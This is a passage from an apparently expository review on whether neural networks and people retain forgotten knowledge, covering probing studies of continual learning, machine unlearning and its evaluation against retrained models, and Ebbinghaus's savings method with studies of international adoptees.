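Trivedi and Melwani take the first three rows as evidence that early layers preserve the old knowledge. But a network cannot keep 104% of what it knew, so something must have been added, and they suggest that later tasks refined the early features. Early layers typically detect general patterns, such as edges and colours, so a probe could learn the first task from them even if the network had never learned it.

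Even before forgetting, the probe on block 1 was more accurate than the probe on block 4, and more accurate than the network itself by either figure for the network's original accuracy. In the trained networks that Alain and Bengio studied, probe accuracy generally rose with depth. Here, training on the first task had apparently added little to what a probe could learn from the earliest features. The clearest sign of change in this experiment is therefore the loss of probe accuracy in block 4.

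Trivedi and Melwani also tried to restore the old answers without training a new readout, by moving the final network's weights in the direction that training on the first task had moved them. Accuracy stayed near chance, and moving the weights in another task's direction did no better. This does not prove that the knowledge was gone, because weights that worked in the original network may not work in one that has since changed.

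Their last measurement compares the main directions of activity before and after the later tasks. The five strongest original directions accounted for 5% of the final activity, 100 for 33% and 300 for 58%. They interpret this as old knowledge spread over many dimensions, but the share always rises as more directions are included. If the measurement used the 512 features from the last block of a standard ResNet-18, 300 random directions would account for about 59% on average, slightly more than the 300 original ones. Five random directions would account for only 1%, so some overlap remains, but features shared by all the tasks could also produce it.

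### Old features or new ones

Probing a network before it learns a task gives a better idea of what training on that task contributed. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, trained a network on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn and, after each one, probed it for all ten, including those it had not yet learned. Probe accuracy for a group jumped when the network learned it, then fell somewhat but stayed above its level from just before. Features from earlier groups therefore could not explain all of the remaining accuracy.

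To test how much of the old arrangement survived, they also rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled the later representations to match the original ones as closely as possible. These operations can't separate classes that have merged, but they recovered about half of the advantage that new readouts had over the original ones. This is stronger evidence of survival than a new readout provides, because it leaves less room for new learning.

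Later tasks could still have improved the general features after the jump, and a probe from before the jump cannot show by how much. Measuring this requires a second network that trains on the same sequence but skips the task in question. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* and found that the advantage of having learned the task shrank almost to zero.

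Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found a possible reason. They distinguish "shallow" forgetting, a loss of accuracy at the network's own readout, from "deep" forgetting, a loss of accuracy in a probe. For each class, they measured how far its average representation extended along the directions the network was using to separate its current classes. When training moved on to a new task without replay, this measure quickly fell to near zero for old classes. It was also near zero for classes the network had not yet been taught, so it does not distinguish forgotten classes from never-learned ones.

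What remains of the old classes lies in directions that the current task does not use. The researchers' theory describes a network near the end of training on a task, and predicts that weight decay shrinks this trace at every step:

trace after n steps = (1 − step size × weight decay)ⁿ × original trace.

With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, for example, the trace halves about every 14,000 steps. Larger probe weights can compensate for a weak signal, but they also amplify any other variation in the same directions. A probe that succeeds now might therefore fail after the network trains further, even if the network's own accuracy on the old task was already zero.

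Even a little replay prevents most deep forgetting. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, replaying a small set of stored images kept the old classes separable, but the network's own readout needed far more images to use that separation. When few images are stored, many different boundaries classify them all correctly, but most of those boundaries misclassify other images. Networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs showed almost no deep forgetting. This need not reflect memory of a particular task, because their features would also help a probe learn tasks the networks had never been taught.

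### Tracking separate features

A probe for a whole task gives a single score, so it can't show which features of the images the network still represents. A single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to follow one pattern by watching one unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these patterns. It converts a representation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the representation from that list. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at a time, each tends to stand for one recurring pattern.

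In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow such patterns through continual learning. They call the patterns concepts, but stress that these only approximate concepts people would recognise. One pattern responded to penguins, another to brown, furry objects, and a less clear one to both backpacks and towers.

In one study, researchers trained ResNet-18 on a task, then trained an autoencoder on the network's representations of that task's images. The autoencoder turned each representation into a list of numbers twice as long, with about ten above zero per image. The researchers then froze the autoencoder, trained ResNet-18 on later tasks, and fed its new representations of the old images into the autoencoder. They treated each number in the list as a concept and counted it as active if it exceeded its original average on at least 5% of the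 images.

A concept could seem to vanish simply because the network now represented it in a different direction. To allow for this, Filus and colleagues trained a linear "translation" from the later representations back to the original ones. If a concept remained inactive after translation, they trained a probe to predict from the later representation which images had originally activated it. A concept that was active at first could have these outcomes:

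| Outcome | Active in the later representation | Active after translation | Can a probe predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Seemingly deleted | No | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Recovered | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Decodable | No | No | Yes |
| Lost | No | No | No |

"Seemingly deleted" is the starting point for the three outcomes below it, so a recovered concept belongs to both categories.

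The experiments used three sequences of tasks. One divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks, another divided 40 classes from Tiny ImageNet into two tasks, and the longest consisted of ten Tiny ImageNet tasks with 20 classes each. Filus and colleagues compared plain training, learning without forgetting, elastic weight consolidation and DER++, which combines replay with distillation. On CIFAR-10, the networks' own readouts had these accuracies:

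| Method | First task, just after learning | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |

In the two-task experiments, the share of concepts that seemed deleted was highest with plain training and elastic weight consolidation. Translation restored many of these concepts. On Tiny ImageNet, almost none still seemed deleted after translation when the network was trained with the learning without forgetting method. A more flexible, nonlinear translation usually did slightly worse than the linear one and at best restored one to three more concepts. In the longest sequence, the probes' accuracy on old concepts fell steadily with plain training and DER++ but hardly changed with learning without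 forgetting.

The methods rank differently on accuracy than on retained concepts. DER++ lost 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and elastic weight consolidation lost 26, yet probes predicted the old concepts better in the network trained with elastic weight consolidation. One explanation is that DER++, which keeps training on old images, may learn new features that classify them equally well. The autoencoder represents only the original features, so such a replacement would register as a deletion.

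The comparison is also flawed because other training settings seem to have differed between the two methods. Elastic weight consolidation has no earlier weights to protect during the first task, so it should do about as well as plain training, but it scored 21 points lower. A network that learned the first task less well may have developed less specialised features, which might be easier to recover. The result therefore can't show that elastic weight consolidation itself preserves concepts well.

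### Why no concept counted as lost

Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but their definition makes a loss almost impossible. They counted a concept as decodable if the probe's F1 score was above zero. This score combines the share of the probe's picks that have the concept with the share of images with the concept that the probe picks, so one correct pick is enough to raise it above zero.

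One of the concepts was active on 76 images. Suppose the test set contained 1,000 images and someone tossed a coin for each one. The tosses would pick about 500 images, including about 38 of the 76, for an F1 score of 0.13. The concept would count as decodable even though the tosses used no information about the images. It would count as lost only if it were missing from every image the probe picked.

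The probes did better than this in the published examples. The F1 score was 0.44 for a concept that responded to birds and 0.28 for one that mixed cats and cars. The average of the probe's accuracy on images with the concept and its accuracy on images without it was 0.88 for the first and 0.75 for the second, where guessing would score 0.50. The later representations therefore contained information about these concepts. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 score may mean that little is recoverable, and that such a concept may be effectively forgotten.

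A more serious problem is that the study doesn't test a network that was never trained on the old task. The translation learns from the original network's representations of the old images. If the last block produces 512 features, the translation has about 263,000 adjustable numbers, far more than a probe for a few classes. Such a translation might be able to reconstruct many of the same concepts from the features of a network trained only on the second task. For instance, a concept for brown, furry objects could reappear because the later tasks also contain furry animals. The study compares the autoencoder's concepts with a version in which the image representations were shuffled, but this tests whether the images that activate a concept resemble one another, not whether the concept comes from the old training.

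*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) used a test that leaves less room for new learning. It distinguishes two ways a network can lose the use of a feature. The feature may move to a new direction that the readout does not follow, and realigning the readout can then restore its use. Or the feature may fade or overlap with others, so that later layers can no longer recover it cleanly.

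Researchers trained an image network on five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes each. To compare its features after each task, they used a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that finds one shared list of features for several networks. They then built a readout for each old task from the features' new directions, weighting each feature by its original importance, without training the readout on labelled images. If the features had only changed direction, this readout should have restored the original accuracy.

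Accuracy recovered on the first task, which shared features with the second, but only marginally on the others. Masip and colleagues conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment. Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Filus and colleagues, because a trained translation can amplify a faded feature, while Masip and colleagues' readout used the features at their current strength. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary. This kind of method can also find different features from one run to the next, and they have not tested how much this affects their conclusions.

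### What success and failure mean

A successful linear probe shows that a representation contains information that a simple readout can use, so the old classes have not become indistinguishable in that layer. A new readout may be enough to get the system working again, wherever the information came from.

Some of the success may still come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in language models. They train one probe on a real task, such as predicting whether a word is a noun or a verb, and another to predict labels assigned to words at random. The second probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies "selectivity". Linear probes tend to be more selective than flexible ones, which can memorise more easily.

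But selectivity can't show where the information came from. General features that help a probe recognise birds would not help it learn random labels, so the probe would be selective even if the network had never been taught to recognise birds. A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for a property of the sentences, so the property was useless for the network's task. Probes could still predict it from the network's representations.

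*Excess Separability* (2026) calls a probe's failure weak evidence that a property is absent, because the failure shows only that a linear readout could not find the property at that point in the network. The information may be easier to read in another layer, as it was in Trivedi and Melwani's early blocks, or it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and an image belongs to one class if the numbers match and to another if they differ. No straight line separates the two classes, but the product of the numbers is always 1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

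A probe's findings also depend on the input, because the probe reads only the activity that the input produces. If a language model stores the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but a question does not retrieve it, the probe may find no trace of it in the model's activity. A different question might still retrieve the fact, just as category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students recall words they seemed to have forgotten.

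## Comparison with a model that was never taught

The most direct way to tell whether a probe succeeds because of memory or general features is to compare the learner with an untaught control, a second learner that goes through the same training but never receives the knowledge in question. An ability that both learners have is not evidence of memory, because the control has nothing to remember. This kind of comparison revealed the trace of A in the two-fact learner.

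### How much of the gain was lost

Hess and colleagues re-examined the claim that representations forget very little, using controls that had never been taught the task being tested. They divided MiniImageNet, a set of 100 classes of photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a network on 19 of the tasks in turn, with a separate readout for each, and left out the remaining one. In each test, the network chose among the five classes of one task, so guessing would score 20%.

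The usual measure of forgetting, the drop in accuracy after a task, makes it hard to compare a network's answers with a probe. Before the network trains on a task, its readout for that task is random and scores about 20%. A probe scores well above that, because earlier tasks have already taught the network useful features. Training on the task therefore adds less to the probe's accuracy, and later training has less to take away. Hess and colleagues allow for this by dividing the loss by the gain:

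relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it).

The made-up figures below show the difference this makes.

| | Just before | Just after | Later | Drop | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | 20% | 80% | 26% | 54 points | 90% |
| Probe | 65% | 85% | 67% | 18 points | 90% |

The answers and the representation have both lost nine tenths of what the task added, although the representation seems three times as robust when judged by the drop. The real network showed this pattern on its sixth task, where answers and probe both lost nearly all of their gain. The only exceptions were the first few tasks, where the answers lost almost everything but probes kept a substantial part of the gain.

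### Leaving out one task

To find out whether the network really remembered those early tasks, Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. They then probed both networks for the missing task:

advantage of having been taught = probe accuracy of the taught network − probe accuracy of the network that skipped the task.

For the first task, this advantage fell from 23.4 points just after training to 0.1 points by the end of the sequence, with a standard error of 0.4. For the next eight tasks, it began at 12 to 17 points and ended at 0.2 to 2.3. The average over all nine fell from 15.4 points to 1.0.

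Relative forgetting can miss such a loss because its starting point is fixed. Suppose that a probe's accuracy on the first task rises from 40% to 64% during training on that task and ends at 60% after later tasks. Relative forgetting is only 17%. But if a network that was never taught the first task also ends at 60%, the taught network has no advantage left. During the first task, a network begins to learn features useful for photographs in general, and later tasks teach many of the same features. Hess and colleagues leave open how many of these are simple, such as edges, and how many are more meaningful, such as eyes or car tyres.

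The taught network may have kept the shared features throughout, since the comparison doesn't show that it lost them and learned them again. Either way, it would have had them without being taught the old task. Davari and colleagues reported high probe scores, as did Trivedi and Melwani, but without testing a network that had never been taught the old task, so nobody knows how close such a network would have come to those scores.

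A small memory may have survived. All nine final differences are positive, but they are not independent because the same taught networks appear in each. Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large to draw a conclusion. A linear probe could also miss a trace that would make the task quicker to relearn.

### The cost to general knowledge

Hess and colleagues tested whether forgetting is harmful when later tasks replace what a network forgets. They saved a copy of the network after every task, joined the copies' representations and trained one probe on the result. The joined representation kept what the network had learned at each stage, even if the network later forgot it. After the first task, its accuracy on the task left out of training improved by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The joined representation is much larger, which could itself help, but the conclusion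 that forgetting is harmful held when the researchers reduced its size.

They also tested several protection methods. The table shows probe accuracy just after learning, averaged over tasks, and the total gain on the unseen task compared with an untrained network.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Gain on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0% | 24.9 points |
| Saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 points |
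| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 79.2% | 25.9 points |
| Learning without forgetting | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| Separate parts of the network for each task | 79.2% | 19.5 points |

Learning without Forgetting came closest to the saved copies. Of the three methods that protect a shared network, it was the only one that kept a clear advantage over an untaught control on the sixth task. Giving each task its own part of the network completely prevented forgetting, but what the network learned for one task was less useful for others.

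### Learners that start level

Replay and the penalty on weight changes both reduced relative forgetting, but networks trained with them had also learned less initially. Dividing the points lost by the points gained does not fully correct for that difference. Suppose one learner goes from 20% to 90% and then falls to 62%, while another goes from 20% to 40% and then falls to 28%. The first has lost more points, 28 against 12, but the second has lost a larger share of its gain, 60% against 40%. To find out which one retains knowledge better, a researcher needs learners that reached the same level before the forgetting began.

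Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they studied musical knowledge in models that accept both sound and text. Such a model can judge the mood of "Für Elise" from a recording or from a written description. The researchers trained four models to answer questions about music using both kinds of input, then trained them on wrong answers, again using both. They scored each answer by its similarity to the correct one. For one model, Qwen2-Audio, the score fell by 0.289 with written descriptions and by 0.235 with recordings.

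The text route might have lost more simply because it had gained more. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the difference between the routes for questions with the same initial gain:

forgetting = constant + effect of the text route + slope × initial gain.

The effect of the text route was 0.057 after adjusting for gain, about the same as the unadjusted difference of 0.054, so unequal gains do not seem to explain the difference. The adjustment is imperfect because the score after the first training is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. If that score happens to be too high, both look larger.

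Matching the learners from the start avoids this. In another experiment, the model received the same descriptions either as text or read aloud by a synthetic voice, and it scored 0.777 either way after the first training. It then forgot about the same amount in both cases when judged by its answers, but somewhat less with speech when judged by the probabilities it gave to the correct answers.

The study compares two routes into one model and has no control model that was never taught. The models already knew a good deal about music, and the test used recordings that were not in the training material, so it measured how well a general ability survived, not whether the models remembered particular facts.

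### The retrained model as a standard

Unlearning means changing a trained model on purpose so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. A developer might do this because someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted, or because the material is dangerous. Here the untaught model is the target. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, count unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the material. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between the two:

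distance = average over test questions of (unlearned model's prediction − retrained model's prediction)².

A model that has forgotten something and a model that was never taught it count as equivalent if the distance between them is small enough. By this standard, forgetting is complete when nobody can tell the two models apart.

An unlearned model can differ from one that was never taught the data by forgetting too much as well as too little. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) points out that an update can easily ruin a model's predictions on the deleted data without bringing the model any closer to a retrained one. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", adds that unlearning should not suppress an ability that the retrained model would have. Suppose a model was never trained on text about the first gig at the Boardwalk but has learned that Oasis and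 the club are both from Manchester. Asked who played the gig, it might answer "Oasis" 8% of the time. An unlearned model would differ from this one if it never answered "Oasis", or if it did so 40% of the time.

Retraining a large language model for every deletion would cost too much, so *Position* allows researchers to use the best available substitute if they say what it is. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test for the influence of deleted data that doesn't require a retrained model.

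If a model learned the material last, its developer can easily get a reference model by keeping a copy from just before that training. Many tests of unlearning work this way, teaching a model about invented people, but their results may be too optimistic. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same unlearning to recently added knowledge and to knowledge from the original training. The recent knowledge largely disappeared in the first pass over the data, while the older knowledge declined much more slowly. They also found that a test can overstate forgetting if it reuses the examples from the unlearning.

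Chance differences between training runs also complicate the comparison. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) shows that the same unlearning method can give different results on models that differ only in the random choices made during training. A result from one starting model may not be representative.

### Why the order of training matters

A more basic obstacle is that the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model acquired its knowledge. Yu and colleagues prove this for a class of linear learners, with methods that use only the material to be removed. Many unlearning methods work this way. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss on that material.

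In the two-fact example, the target for unlearning A is a learner trained only on B, which has weights (−0.6, −0.8) and answers −0.6 to A. A learner trained on A and then B has weights (0.04, −1.28). Gradient ascent on A with a step size of 0.1 multiplies this learner's error on A by 1.1 at every step. Its answer to A reaches −0.55 after five steps and −0.70 after six, so it passes the target's answer of −0.6 and keeps falling. When it passes −0.6, the learner's answer to B is −1.38, while the target's is −1.

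A learner that trained on B and then A has weights (1, −0.8). Its answer to A is exactly right, so the gradient is zero and gradient ascent never changes the weights. The two learners trained on the same facts, but no fixed number of steps makes both match the target.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models. They trained models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning to one of the datasets. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned that dataset last. Their argument does not cover methods that also use the retained data or that prepare for deletion during the original training.

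### Same answers, different networks

A model that has unlearned something may still hold the knowledge, even if it gives the same answers as a model that was never taught it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs matched almost perfectly. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

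The researchers also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to reproduce the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control. All three networks had given nearly the same answers before learning Korean, so the first network's advantage must have come from something in its weights that could not be seen in its answers. An experiment in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

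A model made to forget data can also differ in its internal activity from one retrained without that data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models that pass the usual tests of their outputs often still contain recoverable information about the deleted data. They still differed from retrained models after accounting for the variation between retraining runs.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared unlearned image-and-text models with a model trained only on the retained data. Among the unlearned models that still performed well on those data, unlearning had brought 78% closer to the retrained model's test scores but moved 94% farther from it in internal activity. These models had reached a different internal state from that of an untaught network, despite scoring similarly.

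### What the weights can't prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a match in the weights would not settle whether a model was trained on particular data, because different data can produce the same weights. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and two batches with no examples in common can have nearly the same average.

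In the two-fact learner, suppose that fact C has input (−1, 0) and target −1. Its gradient is the same as A's whatever the current weights, so training on C instead of A produces exactly the same weights at every step. Someone who inspects the final learner, or even saved copies from every stage, cannot tell whether it learned A or C.

Thudi and colleagues argue that a dishonest developer could claim to have unlearned an example without changing the model, by rewriting the training log so that other examples appear to have produced the same steps. In experiments with a small digit-recognition network, they found substitute batches that reproduced individual training steps with an error of about one part in a million on their measure of distance. They conclude that a claim to have unlearned something can only be a claim about the procedure, which outsiders must be able to audit.

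Later work weakens this argument in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites evidence that small rounding errors make an exact substitution unrealistic, and proves under certain assumptions that suitable substitutes are extremely rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the call for audits with a cryptographic method for proving that a developer carried out the unlearning. The method includes defences against two known ways of substituting data.

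Two networks with identical weights respond the same way to any question and any further training, so no test of the networks themselves can show that one forgot a fact the other never learned.

### Filtered models and unlearned ones

Language models trained on filtered text provide larger-scale controls that were never taught the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on versions without documents related to biological weapons. They tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. They also suppressed the fully trained model's knowledge of such material after training, mainly by scrambling its internal activity on it.

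The untaught models were also useful for checking the test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model could therefore do much better than chance without knowing the subject, and O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

On direct questions, filtering and suppression worked about equally well. Suppression did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on related material as the suppressed ones. Later training on unrelated text also brought back suppressed knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text can't have taught the models the biology, so the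 suppressed models must still have stored it.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it to answer correctly, but the suppressed models often could not. By the standard of *Position*, suppression had gone too far, because it removed an ability that untaught models have. However, that may be an advantage for a developer who wants to prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and suppression worked well together.

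Filtering only approximates never teaching, because the filter can miss relevant documents and a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains. A model trained on filtered data is still a much closer approximation than an unrelated model, because its design and amount of training were the same as the original's.

### Harder to teach than a beginner

A model made to forget a fact can be harder to teach that fact than a model that never learned it. After 20 steps of gradient ascent on A, the two-fact learner that trained on A and then B answers −5.46 to A. With the same step size, it would need 47 ordinary training steps to come within 0.05 of the right answer, while the learner that trained only on B would need 33.

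In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) produced a larger effect in language models by suppressing knowledge during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. In some models, they also interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives this amount as a multiple of what the model trained with filtering alone needed.

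| Number of weights | Filtered documents | Filtered words | Filtered documents, later unlearning | Filtered documents, suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 1.00 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

The figures for later unlearning do not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' finding that suppressed models are much easier to teach than filtered ones. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model trained without most of the medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues applied it to a model trained on the full data.

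In the two-fact learner, the delay comes entirely from starting farther from the right answer. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models also started out worse on medical questions than models with filtered documents alone. Their lower starting point can't fully explain their delay, because at the largest size, the model with later unlearning did even worse on those questions at first but caught up after only 1.47 times as much text. Glarou and Jaggi do not know whether suppression during training leaves less medical knowledge in the model or changes how the model organises what it knows.

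The suppressed models could still be taught. Even the largest reached the target with medical text amounting to only about 0.01% of its original training. At the two largest sizes, the models with filtered words had caught up with the suppressed ones on medical questions by the end of the experiment. Each model also came from a single original training run, and suppression damaged some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues tried another way of going beyond filtering, adding documents containing false biology to the training text, but this brought no clear benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores.

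Learning speed is an imperfect measure of how much a network remembers. If a network learns something faster than an otherwise similar network that was never taught it, it probably retains a trace of it. If it learns no faster, it may have no trace, or other changes may have made it harder to teach and offset the trace's benefit. Loss of plasticity could do this in any network after long training, even if nobody had tried to suppress its knowledge.

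## How fast lost knowledge is relearned, in people and in networks

Psychologists have used relearning speed to measure memory since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments on himself. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, then relearned them after a delay. If relearning took less effort, some of the original memory had probably survived, even if he could no longer recite the list.

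### Ebbinghaus's measure

Savings are the effort spared by earlier learning, as a share of the original effort:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn.

The effort can be measured in minutes, repetitions or training steps. If someone needs 20 trials to learn a list and 12 to relearn it, the savings are (20 − 12)/20, or 40%. They are 0% if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 100% if the person still knows the whole list.

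Savings can reveal memories that recall misses, because recall has a threshold. In a recall test, a trace slightly too weak to bring a syllable to mind looks the same as no trace at all. But even a weak trace shortens relearning, which only has to supply what is missing. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) reanalyses data that illustrate this. Ebbinghaus needed about 32 readings, or 1,270 seconds, to learn a set of six lists. When he stopped after 8 readings, he was far from able to recite the lists, but the next day he learned them in 1,167 seconds, 103 fewer than usual.

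Recognition tests can also miss weak memories. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, cites work by Nelson (1978) and MacLeod (1988) in which savings in relearning revealed memories that recall or recognition had missed.

Murre and Chessa prove that savings equal the share of a memory's strength that remains, provided that strength grows in proportion to learning time. If a list took 20 trials to learn and keeps 40% of its strength, relearning it takes 12 trials, a saving of 40%. In one experiment, Ebbinghaus's savings after one day were 33.7%. From this figure alone, Murre and Chessa predicted his relearning times in another experiment, in which he had read lists between 8 and 64 times the day before. For 8 readings they predicted about 1,162 seconds, 5 fewer than he took.

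Measured savings can depend on when training stops. When the two-fact learner relearns A, its error shrinks by a tenth at every step. The surviving trace lets it finish in 42% fewer steps than an untaught control if training stops at an error of 0.5, but only 12% fewer if it stops at 0.05. Savings from experiments with different stopping points are therefore not directly comparable.

Practice creates another problem. People get better at learning syllables in general, so they may relearn an old list faster without remembering any of it. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before his main experiments to reduce this effect. Networks also pick up general skills, and the best safeguard is to replace the learner's own first attempt with an untaught control:

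savings = (control's effort − taught learner's effort) / control's effort.

### Birth languages that people no longer know

Children adopted into another country often suddenly stop hearing their birth language. They soon forget it, and as adults they usually have no memory of it. People who grew up in the new country and never heard the birth language can serve as controls.

*Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (Pierce, Klein and colleagues, 2014) used brain scans to look for traces of Chinese in children adopted by French-speaking families. The children had left China at an average age of 12.8 months and had heard no Chinese for 12.6 years. During the scan they had to tell apart Chinese tones, changes in pitch that distinguish otherwise identical words. French has no such tones.

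In the adopted children, the tones activated a region on the left side of the brain, as they did in children who spoke both Chinese and French. French speakers who had never been exposed to Chinese used the right side instead. The study included 48 girls aged 9 to 17, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*. A follow-up with the same three groups, *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), included 21 adoptees, about a dozen bilinguals and 10 French speakers.

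The scans suggest that the adoptees' brains still treated tones as part of language, but the study did not test whether the girls could relearn Chinese faster. In the follow-up, all three groups did equally well on a memory task with invented French words, yet the adoptees' brain activity again resembled that of the bilinguals. This similarity is weaker evidence of a trace of Chinese, because the adoptees and bilinguals had also started French later than the controls.

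Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, measured a brain response that doesn't require attention. The participants were 19 young adults adopted from China to Sweden, 22 native Chinese speakers and 22 native Swedish speakers who had never learned Chinese. They watched a silent film while a repeated syllable played, and electrodes recorded how their brains reacted when the syllable occasionally changed. Some changes were in a Chinese tone and others in a Swedish vowel.

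The adoptees and the Chinese speakers reacted more strongly to the tone than to the vowel, while the Swedish speakers reacted about equally to both. The adoptees' difference was between those of the other two groups. The adoptees had no training before the test, so the experiment couldn't have retaught them the tones, but some had made short visits to China or taken Chinese lessons in their first years at school. "Irreversible" is also a strong word for a response that was measured once, in people of about 20, and that nobody tried to change.

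The clearest test of savings comes from the Netherlands. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, trained 29 adults adopted from Korea and 29 Dutch controls to distinguish three Korean consonants that all sound like "t" to Dutch listeners. The Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" differ only in which of these consonants comes first. Participants completed 13 sessions of 75 trials over 10 to 12 days. In each trial they heard an invented word, chose which consonant it began with, and learned whether they were right.

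The adoptees and the controls did equally badly before training, but the adoptees then improved faster. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) reports that the difference in improvement was greatest between the first test and the one halfway through training. Both groups also recorded the consonants at the start and end of the training, and Korean listeners judged the recordings. The adoptees' pronunciation improved more, although nobody had trained them to pronounce the consonants. According to *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months*, those adopted in their first months also applied the distinction to other consonants better than the controls did, without further training.

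Several details make it unlikely that the adoptees knew more Korean or tried harder. On a test of childhood vocabulary, the adoptees scored 46% and the controls 48%. Half of the controls were siblings or partners of adoptees, and a similar number in each group had visited Korea. *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure* examines another explanation, that switching languages in childhood makes people better at learning speech sounds of any kind. Choi and colleagues reject it because the two groups were equally good at telling apart sounds from other languages.

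Longer exposure to Korean did not produce a larger advantage. Of the 29 adoptees, 14 had left Korea before they were six months old and 15 at 17 months or later, when they would already have been talking. Both groups benefited about equally from the training.

### Studies that found no advantage

In *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families. They did no better on tests of Korean than French speakers who had never been exposed to it. Oh, Au and colleagues report in *Childhood Language Memory in Adult Heritage Language (Re)Learners* that the adoptees' brain scans also showed no memory of Korean, and that a 2004 study by Ventureyra and colleagues found no advantage in distinguishing Korean speech sounds.

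Neither study retrained its participants, so their results are compatible with those from the Netherlands, where the adoptees also had no advantage before training. They are harder to reconcile with the two brain studies of Chinese, which found traces without retraining. The French adoptees had left Korea between the ages of three and eight, so they had heard more of their birth language than the children from China. Oh and colleagues suggest that babies may learn tones earlier than consonants, but they consider the question open.

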